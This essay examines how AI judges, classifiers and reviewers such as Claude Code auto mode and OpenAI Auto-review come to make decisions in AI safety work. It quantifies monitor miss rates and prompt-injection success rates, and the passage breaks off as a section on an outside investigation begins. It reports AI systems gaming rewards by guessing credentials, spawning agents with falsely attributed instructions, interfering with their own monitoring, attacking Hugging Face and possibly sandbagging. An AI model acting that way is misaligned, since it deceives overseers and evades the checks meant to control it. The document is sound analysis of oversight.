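# When AI Judgments Become Decisions in AI Safety Work

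## How a model's judgment comes to decide

Before a company releases a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, someone has to choose the documents it learns from, grade its answers in safety tests, and decide whether the results are good enough for release. People once made most of these judgments, but language models now make many of them, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the practice's weaknesses, defines the judge as a function that takes one or more samples and a context (instructions, criteria, examples) and returns a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale.

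That definition does not specify how the output is used. It may be an **advisory signal**, which a person considers before deciding, or a **gate**, which determines whether an action, a piece of data or a model goes forward. It may also be a **de facto gate**, which is officially advisory but in practice settles the outcome because people do not check it or almost never overrule it.

A judge's power over the outcome can matter more than its accuracy. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, point out that many automated pipelines execute a judge's output without a person reading it first. They argue that a judge that agrees with people only 60% of the time is harmless if it only breaks ties among acceptable answers, but dangerous if it can overwrite a correct consensus.

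### One model, from training data to release

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published a system card (the report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A successor followed in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but the September *System Card* (2026) is detailed enough to trace where model judgments enter the process. Like most public evidence on this subject, it is a company's account of its own work.

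The first judgments come before training. Anthropic cleaned its training data with several methods, including classification, in which a program sorts documents into categories. A classifier used as a filter decides by design, because the model never learns from the documents the classifier rejects.

Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, acted as a grader, scoring samples of these attempts against written criteria. Among other things, it looked for cheating that earned a reward, and estimated the rate at about 0.06% on a large family of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. But it was manual review that exposed one of the more serious problems in the training run: some tasks in which the model operates a computer were rewarding it for guessing login credentials.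 Anthropic then audited all of its computer-use environments and withdrew about half of them from future runs.

For the finished model, Anthropic ran about 4,100 test sessions with an **automated red-teamer**, a model that invents and runs tests meant to draw bad behavior out of another model. The sessions used about 2,100 largely handwritten scenarios. Claude Mythos 5, the previous version, and a variant of it without safeguards conducted the sessions. Mythos 5 also judged the transcripts on several dozen dimensions. Across the whole alignment assessment, experts read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts.

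Researchers also looked inside the network. A **feature label** is a short description, written by a model, of what a direction or unit inside a neural network represents. Anthropic used a related tool that turns the network's internal state at a given word into an English explanation. A Claude-based investigator searched these explanations for places where the internal state differed from what the model had written. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups. By November, this process also ended in a score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model rated each transcript of the successor from 1 to 10 for signs that the successor privately recognized a test and acted on that recognition, and that 43% scored 6 or higher.

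Once the model is in use, it runs commands and edits files, and another classifier approves or blocks those actions, an arrangement Anthropic calls auto mode. In one internal case, Fable 5.1 tried to start a second agent with an instruction falsely attributed to the human user, and auto mode blocked the command. Anthropic also checks internal traffic afterwards. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), two monitors do this, sampling different types of traffic at different rates.

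Finally, Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the assessment itself. It gave the model a near-final draft of the alignment chapter and access to many internal Slack channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything important. The review described the draft as accurate and "unusually candid", with reservations about what it left out. Anthropic published the review and answered each reservation. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a similar review.

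People still decide whether to release a model, under procedures that differ between companies, but it is harder to see how they get from the evidence to the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, though he thinks most of its decisions are good. If he is right, people formally make the final decision, but models have produced or selected much of the evidence behind it.

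### A working test

A process diagram will not reveal a de facto gate, since the diagram shows a person at the end either way. Four questions are more useful:

1. Does a person see the item?
2. Does that person have the time and the information to disagree?
3. Does the person ever disagree?
4. Does disagreement change the outcome?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the model's judgment decides. Mythos 5's review of the draft was advisory by this test, because it was short and staff who knew the underlying work read it and rejected parts of it. Most of the red-teaming scores fail the first question because nobody opened the transcripts behind them.

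Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of the company's coding tool approved roughly 93% of the agent's permission requests, and paid less attention to each request as the number grew. The approval rate alone is little evidence that users approved too readily, because most of the requests may have been fine. The rate at which people overrule a judgment has to be compared with the rate at which the judgment is wrong. If a judge errs on 5% of items and reviewers overrule it on 0.1%, they are correcting at most one error in fifty. Making that comparison requires an independent check of at least a sample of the judge's work.

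### Three routes from advice to gate

The usual explanation for automated grading is the volume of work. According to *LLM judges on trial*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, human grading is slow and expensive, and researchers turned to models as the number of evaluations grew. At ten minutes a session, one person would need about 680 hours, or 17 working weeks, to read the 4,100 red-teaming sessions for a single model. The same shift is happening in software. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. An automated reviewer inspects proposed changes before the merge, while people remain responsible for approval, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). The share of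 changes that people read carefully can shrink without anyone deciding that the automated review is final.

**Defaults.** A judgment can also take effect unless someone objects. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used to ask the user before each action. The software developer Simon Willison reports that auto mode, in which an action runs if a classifier approves it, became the default for new sessions on most plans on August 14, 2026. The user can still intervene, but has to notice the problem before the command finishes. Similarly, when transcripts are monitored after the fact, those that aren't flagged count as clean.

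**Merged scores.** When many judgments are combined into one number, people may act on it without checking the individual judgments. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model is asked for the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 football World Cup. It reasons that Qatar was the host, that the capital of Qatar is Dubai, and that the answer is therefore Dubai. The logic is valid, but one fact is wrong. A single "quality" score may still be high, and it would not show which part failed.

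They also tested the same judge with different levels of authority. On 300 questions that required combining facts from documents, a majority vote among candidate answers was right 15.3% of the time, and a judge with full authority was right 15.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 17.3% under a rule that let the judge overturn the majority only when the judge's preferred answer appeared in the evidence and the majority's did not. The rule could also substitute a separately derived answer if neither of the others had support. In a further set of 30 questions, the judge with full authority did 10 points worse than the majority vote. Both differences come from only a few questions, five for the rule's gain over the judge with full authority and three for the 10-point loss. The tests still show that a designer can set a judge's authority separately from its accuracy.

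Anthropic publishes its red-teaming results separately for many dimensions, which avoids the crudest form of merging. But each published figure is an average over about 4,100 sessions, so changing one session's score from 1 to 10 would raise the average by about 0.002. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

Even a plain pass or fail verdict can change when the same judge grades the same item again. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, repeatedly ran an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. With the tool's original settings, verdicts on borderline items flipped between identical runs, in the worst case about half the time over 20 runs. Setting the grader's randomness to zero helped, but one or two of seven borderline items still flipped. An evaluator who reports the verdict from a single run may therefore be reporting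 noise.

### Reading a judge's error rates

What a gate lets through depends on three quantities. The **miss rate**, or false-negative rate, is the share of bad items that the judge passes. The **false-alarm rate**, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags. The **base rate** is the share of all items that are bad.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts are bad, and a judge misses 20% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

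| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags, about 14%, are right. Harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. If 20% of the transcripts were bad, 80% of the same judge's flags would be right. An evaluator who tests a judge on a set full of bad examples will therefore overestimate what share of its flags will be right in ordinary traffic.

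Reviewers need about 96 hours to read all 575 flagged transcripts at ten minutes each. Six in seven flags are false, which gives them reason to start skimming. Even diligent review corrects only the false alarms. Nobody reads the transcripts the judge passed, so its verdict is final for the 20 bad ones among them. A random spot check of 100 passed transcripts would include none of the bad ones about four times in five.

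Raw agreement is a poor summary of all this. The judge in the example gives the correct verdict on about 95% of transcripts, but a judge that passed everything would score 99%. Researchers therefore often report **Cohen's kappa**, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave verdicts at their usual rates but ignored the item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge in the example has a chance agreement of about 93.4% and a kappa of about 0.22, while the judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0. Kappa also changes with the base rate. If 20% of the transcripts were bad and the two error rates stayed the same, the example judge's kappa would be 0.75.

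*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) compared an automated release gate for an AI application with two human evaluators on 60 test cases, 40 from runs that had passed the gate and 20 from runs that had failed. One evaluator agreed with the gate 63.3% of the time, but kappa was 0.000, meaning they agreed no more often than expected by chance. If both gave simple pass-or-fail verdicts, these figures imply that the evaluator passed about 54 of the 60 cases, so most of the agreement came from the evaluator passing nearly everything. The paper's explanation is that the gate checks structure while people look at content. Even if that is right, the gate's verdict could not stand in for the evaluator's.

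### Where opinions divide

One view is that models should decide wherever they make fewer mistakes than the people they replace. Cat Wu of Anthropic, whom Willison quotes, made this claim about auto mode, describing its main risks as "far lower than the average human reviewer". A second view is that people should keep consequential decisions even when models judge well, because someone has to be accountable for the result and able to notice when the models are all wrong at once. A third view, close to UK AISI's position, is that people should delegate a judgment to a model only after testing it on that specific task.

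Much of the disagreement is about questions of fact. One is how often each kind of judgment is wrong at the base rates found in practice. Another is whether the judge and the model it judges, which are often closely related, fail on the same cases. People also disagree about what those who approve a release have actually read, and about whether a company can organize human review so that reviewers are still paying attention at the five-hundredth flag.

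## The case for letting model judgments decide

The argument for letting a model decide depends on how it compares with the person it replaces. A model that makes mistakes may still be the better choice if that person has stopped looking at the items. The model can also read every item without getting tired, so its thousandth judgment should be about as good as its first.

The best evidence comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In Anthropic's auto mode and a similar system at OpenAI, a second model answers most of the agent's permission requests in the user's place. Both companies use their systems internally and have published error rates.

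### What the human approvals were worth

Claude Code's users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone proves little, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they are clearly willing to disagree with it. Part of the gap is to be expected, because users can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, whereas most single commands are routine.

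Many users had already stopped answering some or all approval requests. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips requests altogether. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program.

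Research from outside the two companies supports the same conclusion. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who reported none (43%). The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but nothing in the survey suggests that close review is normal.

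Even an attentive user may not have enough information to know when to refuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

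A user who cannot tell what a command will do, and approves almost every one, has little control over the agent. Replacing that user with a model therefore gives up less control than it appears to on a process diagram.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic set out the design of auto mode in March 2026, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Each action that the agent proposes goes through up to four steps:

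1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, run immediately. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the later steps.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can inspect them later in the project's version history.
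3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, which in March was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to err on the side of blocking.
4. If that answer is to block, the same model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and gives a final verdict.

The classifier has to work out whether the user authorized the action, not just whether the action relates to the user's goal. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in a software project), and the agent tries to delete matching branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block the deletion because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

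The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because the agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removes the results of commands and web requests because they may contain a **prompt injection**, text in which an attacker tries to redirect the agent. Without this information, the classifier cannot tell, for example, whether an agent that cancels a computing job by its number looked the number up or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching agents that went too far when it read the full transcript. It missed the fewest when it read only the actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

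When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If no user is present, the session ends. People therefore still decide some cases, but only after the classifier has blocked the agent repeatedly.

### How often auto mode was wrong in March

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, used to measure false alarms. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorized. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go.

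| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage exists to reduce interruptions. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, it cuts the number blocked from about 850 to about 40, but it also more than doubles the miss rate on overeager actions. Anthropic could have caught more by running the filter alone, but it judged that users would not put up with that many interruptions.

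The 17% figure comes from about nine missed actions in a sample of 52, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried made the classifier worse overall.

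*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, found a much larger gap. It gave auto mode tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or scope was not. Across 253 actions that changed something, the system as a whole had a miss rate of 81.0%, largely because the agent did the damage through file edits that never reached the classifier. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the figure does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary work. But a more accurate classifier would not catch these edits, because step 2 of the design lets them bypass it.

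### The comparison with people

To test whether a model does better than the person it replaces, researchers need to have both judge the same commands. Anthropic ran such a test and published the results in August 2026, a week before making auto mode the default on most plans. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which was never run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

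The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers also became less likely to stop dangerous commands as sessions went on, which is consistent with research on human vigilance. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

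| | Tester stopped | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode passed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier passed, about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. So the testers did worst on the commands the classifier missed, perhaps because some dangerous commands are hard for anyone to recognize. Having them review the commands that auto mode passed would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is the strongest result in favor of letting the model decide, because it counts against the common compromise of having a person confirm everything the model passes.

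It is less certain how far the result extends, because the testers were not working in their own code and had nothing to lose if a command went wrong. Real stakes might make people more careful, but the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues gives little reason to expect it. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

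A more serious limit is that the study compared auto mode with habitual clicking, not careful review. A reviewer who sees five requests a day, with time to investigate each, might do far better than one who sees fifty in an afternoon. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which removed the user's main advantage over a classifier, knowing what they meant. The classifier has to infer this, and most of its misses in March came from inferring it wrongly. The published results also give no false-alarm rates for the same sessions, and a judge that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's low false-alarm rate in March makes excessive blocking an unlikely explanation for its score, but Anthropic measured that rate on different actions and an earlier version.

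### Evidence from real sessions and planned attacks

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to such analysis. It had a model grade the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

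This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they also depend on what the pipeline flagged. If it flagged more trivial incidents in auto mode, auto mode would look safer even if it wasn't. A model also did the grading, so this part of the case for trusting model judgments already relies on them. Having people independently check a sample would have addressed that objection.

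Anthropic brought in two outside groups to test the classifier against planned attacks. One of them, the British AI safety organization Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

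The other group, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, running each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% even with no approval step, so the test showed almost nothing about what the classifier added. The contrast was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% when a reviewing model had to approve its riskier actions. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly afterwards, which could change the 5.83% figure.

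Auto mode may still be insecure, even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. According to Collab365's *A Claude Code test exposes Auto Mode limits*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported getting past it with an ordinary-looking task, though his test was small and others had not confirmed it. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but he wants more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic has solved prompt injection.

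### Judging a command by its effects

Auto mode misses some harm because the text it reads doesn't show it. The same command to clear out old build files may delete only those files in one project but also delete the source code in another, depending on a file that the command reads. Neither a model nor a person can tell which will happen from the command alone.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared auto mode with having no approval step on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 62.7% of runs under auto mode and 71.6% of runs with no approval step. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The tests used another company's model as the agent and replaced Anthropic's classifier model with one of OpenAI's, so the results apply to the design of auto mode, not the product that Anthropic's customers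 use.

They then changed what the approver could see. Their system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records which files the command changed and which connections it attempted, and gives the approver a short report. If the approver objects, the system restores the earlier state. Inside Claude Code, with the same agent and the same approving model, this cut harm on the hidden-damage tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%, and on the broader set from 14.8% to 10.0%. The system wrongly blocked 2.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. In the version outside Claude Code, the typical approval took about three seconds.

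Better information helped the approver far more than stricter judgment did. When the same model received the full conversation but no report of the effects, it let harm through in 17.6% of the hidden-damage tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. People could read such reports too, but an agent may produce hundreds in a session, and a model can read them all. The method cannot undo effects outside the isolated copy, and a program that detects the test environment could behave well until it leaves.

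### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a **sandbox**, an environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. The agent needs permission only to act outside it. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends those requests to a separate agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer reads a condensed transcript and the exact request. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it also receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, and it can look up missing facts. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's turn.

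Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

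Auto-review approved 99% of the requests that reached it, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve, so its value depends on whether the few requests it denies are the dangerous ones. On synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections across three categories of attack. When the injection test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the denial rate fell to 90.2%, though OpenAI considers most of the additional misses minor. On a harder test made up of whole sessions, Auto-review would have rejected at least one action in 96.1% of them.

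OpenAI based its main estimate of usability on requests that users had approved, and found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. Auto-review therefore rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but this agreement does not establish that the approvals were right. OpenAI says that users approve commands they do not fully understand, and if those users were too lenient, Auto-review was also too lenient in some cases.

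OpenAI states broad limits for its reviewer. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also never examines what happens inside the sandbox, so Trębacz and colleagues say it offers no protection against a model strategically hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do the harm without making a request.

By October, Auto-review was mandatory for Codex use within OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026). That month, agents on two internal coding tasks interfered with the monitoring of their own behavior, and no automatic check stopped either run. OpenAI revised Auto-review to block such attempts but has not established why the agents interfered.

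People at OpenAI are still involved in the process. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes fixed network rules and detailed logs that operate alongside the reviewer. When security software reports something unusual, another AI agent examines the logs and passes its analysis to the security team. The team can then focus on a few suspicious events instead of every request, but it again relies on a model's account of what happened.

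### From approving actions to approving code

Automated code review began as an advisory signal. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI and comments on those where it finds a likely problem. They deliberately accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a noisy tool. In their formula, the value of a comment is:

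P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. That is good evidence that the comments are useful, but it does not measure the bugs the reviewer missed. The paper warns that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee, which would turn advice into a de facto gate. Since the same underlying model writes and reviews much of the code, the researchers also watch for signs that it is learning to avoid its own checks, and had found none by December 2025.

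In 2026, several companies gave AI reviewers formal power to block or approve code. OpenAI's reviewer can block code from the company's own engineers, according to a September headline at Four Signals. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that Meta automatically accepts low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a model's review, and that the PyTorch software project now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers.

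Anthropic's Claude Code team has described its rules in the most detail. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) explains that unresolved findings from either of two AI reviews, one for bugs and one for security, block a change. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, though changes to some parts of the code always need at least one. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the change's author. A model therefore decides both whether the code is acceptable and whether anyone else needs to review it.

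From June to September, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This result favors automation, but the total number of reversals may still have risen. If the number of changes doubled and the share reversed fell by 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes than before. The reversal rate also leaves out faults that no one noticed. And the process relies on gradual release and quick repair, which work much better for an ordinary bug than for a leaked secret.

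Most of these figures come from companies that gain when agents run longer without interruption. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presents its classifier as sufficient. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that no mode approves by default, such as deleting critical folders. OpenAI says Auto-review complements good sandbox design, monitoring and an organization's own policies. Willison wants a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, because the most advanced models have proved so effective at getting through firewalls.

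## The case for keeping the decision with people

Coding is a favorable setting for automated approval because people notice many mistakes quickly, such as when a file goes missing or a team has to reverse a change. Mistakes in safety testing can stay hidden for much longer. If a test wrongly shows that a model has no dangerous goals, people may not discover the error until the model is in wide use. The model that graded the test may also have the same fault as the model that took it.

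An AI judge's verdict that a model is safe is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would have been less likely to receive it. Those who want people to make such decisions put the argument more strongly, saying that a judgment nobody can check is not evidence at all. Taken literally, that goes too far, since a judge that has proved reliable on other cases deserves some trust on a new one.

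Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model has hidden dangerous goals. The judge clears 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. After a clean verdict, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.002

The verdict has cut the risk from 1% to about 0.2%. Now suppose the judge is closely related to the model under test and would hide evidence that the model is dangerous. Such a judge might clear dangerous models as often as safe ones, and the risk would stay at 1%. Both judges produce the same clean verdict, so the evaluator cannot tell which risk figure applies without an independent check.

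### A model that helped debug its own tests

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that its evaluation process "increasingly relies on our models". Staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug its own evaluation software, analyze the results and fix problems under time pressure. A **misaligned** model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could have used that access to influence the tests meant to measure its capabilities.

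Anthropic judged the risk small because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The company was monitoring this risk and developing ways to reduce it.

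The lack of evidence is the weaker of the two reasons, because the search for evidence also relied on Claude. The reasoning is only partly circular, though, because Anthropic described a risk to the measurement of capabilities, while its evidence about the model's goals came from simulated scenarios, study of the network's internals, monitoring of early use and outside testing. The statement does not specify which evaluations the model helped to repair, so outsiders cannot tell how much those evaluations overlap with the evidence about its goals.

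In a separate report on the risk of sabotage, Anthropic added that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed that report in March. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment's miss rate (as in the calculation above), which it suspected was higher than Anthropic assumed. METR thought the model's ability to recognize tests might have weakened the results, and it pointed to minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed.

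Some of Anthropic's own results support that doubt. Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, some kinds of misbehavior became modestly more common.

Both reasons in the system card also concern bad intentions and don't cover honest mistakes. If a model misdiagnoses a bug and changes a test so that the test marks correct answers wrong, the capability score falls and the model looks less dangerous than it is. That can happen whatever the model's goals, and a hurried engineer may approve the change without noticing the mistake.

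It is unclear whether Anthropic has changed the practice. The section on the release decision in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has no comparable statement, but staff may have stopped using the model this way or Anthropic may only have stopped mentioning it. Anthropic did add a 24-hour alignment review before employees could use an early version widely. It also disclosed that, late in the evaluation, it had discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and rely too heavily on monitoring the model's written reasoning. Anthropic did not blame AI assistance for these oversights, but it was not confident that it had found them all. By September, the previous version, Mythos 5, was judging the red-teaming sessions for Mythos 5.1, though that does not establish which model was maintaining the test software.

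### What the critics want instead

The February statement drew criticism from close readers of these documents. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), described most of the card's contents as "Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no supervision from humans". That description fits the alignment assessment, where automated audits covered thousands of transcripts, better than the biology tests, which included expert red-teaming and a trial with human participants. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6, but he no longer trusted the company's procedures to reveal in time whether releasing a future Opus 5 would be a mistake.

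Other critics, whom Mowshowitz quotes, were more concerned about who controls the process. Peter Wildeford, who writes on AI policy, credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent evaluators with real authority. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous, but objected that Anthropic was evaluating its own work as the stakes were rising. He also cautioned against simply punishing the most transparent company, because others still do not disclose such things, and said it would be a more serious warning sign if Anthropic stopped disclosing them. Mowshowitz likewise considers Anthropic's disclosures far better than its competitors', and says that OpenAI did the same thing with GPT-5.3-Codex.

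One of Anthropic's checks illustrates how little a human reviewer may add. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model was **sandbagging**, or deliberately underperforming, on tests of dangerous capabilities. According to the second part of Mowshowitz's review, researchers had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts for sandbagging or anything else of concern. A researcher then reviewed the grader's responses that gave a sandbagging score above zero or a general concern score of at least 3 out of 10, and found no explicit sandbagging. But the procedure did not call for anyone to read the transcripts that Sonnet 4.5 had cleared, and Anthropic acknowledged that subtle sandbagging could easily escape a check like this.

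Returning a decision to people does not by itself make it rigorous. Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's automated tests of research ability that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out the next danger threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. At first, two said the model could already replace such a researcher in their field, and three said it probably could within three months, given better tools. When Anthropic contacted these five, each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the final count was zero out of 16.

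Mowshowitz suspects that the follow-up amounted to a reminder of which answer the company needed, and Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed to the potential for groupthink and social pressure. So these critics want the judgment to come from a person who does not depend on the company and has time to do the work. Outsiders had little time with Opus 4.6. UK AISI tested an early version for three working days, and Apollo Research did not reach a formal assessment.

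### AI analysts in an outside investigation

Three outside researchers ran into the same problem in August 2026, after OpenAI invited them to study what its agents had done and why. The previous month, while taking a cybersecurity test, the agents had communicated with one another without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the researchers worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is unusually frank about how much they relied on AI.

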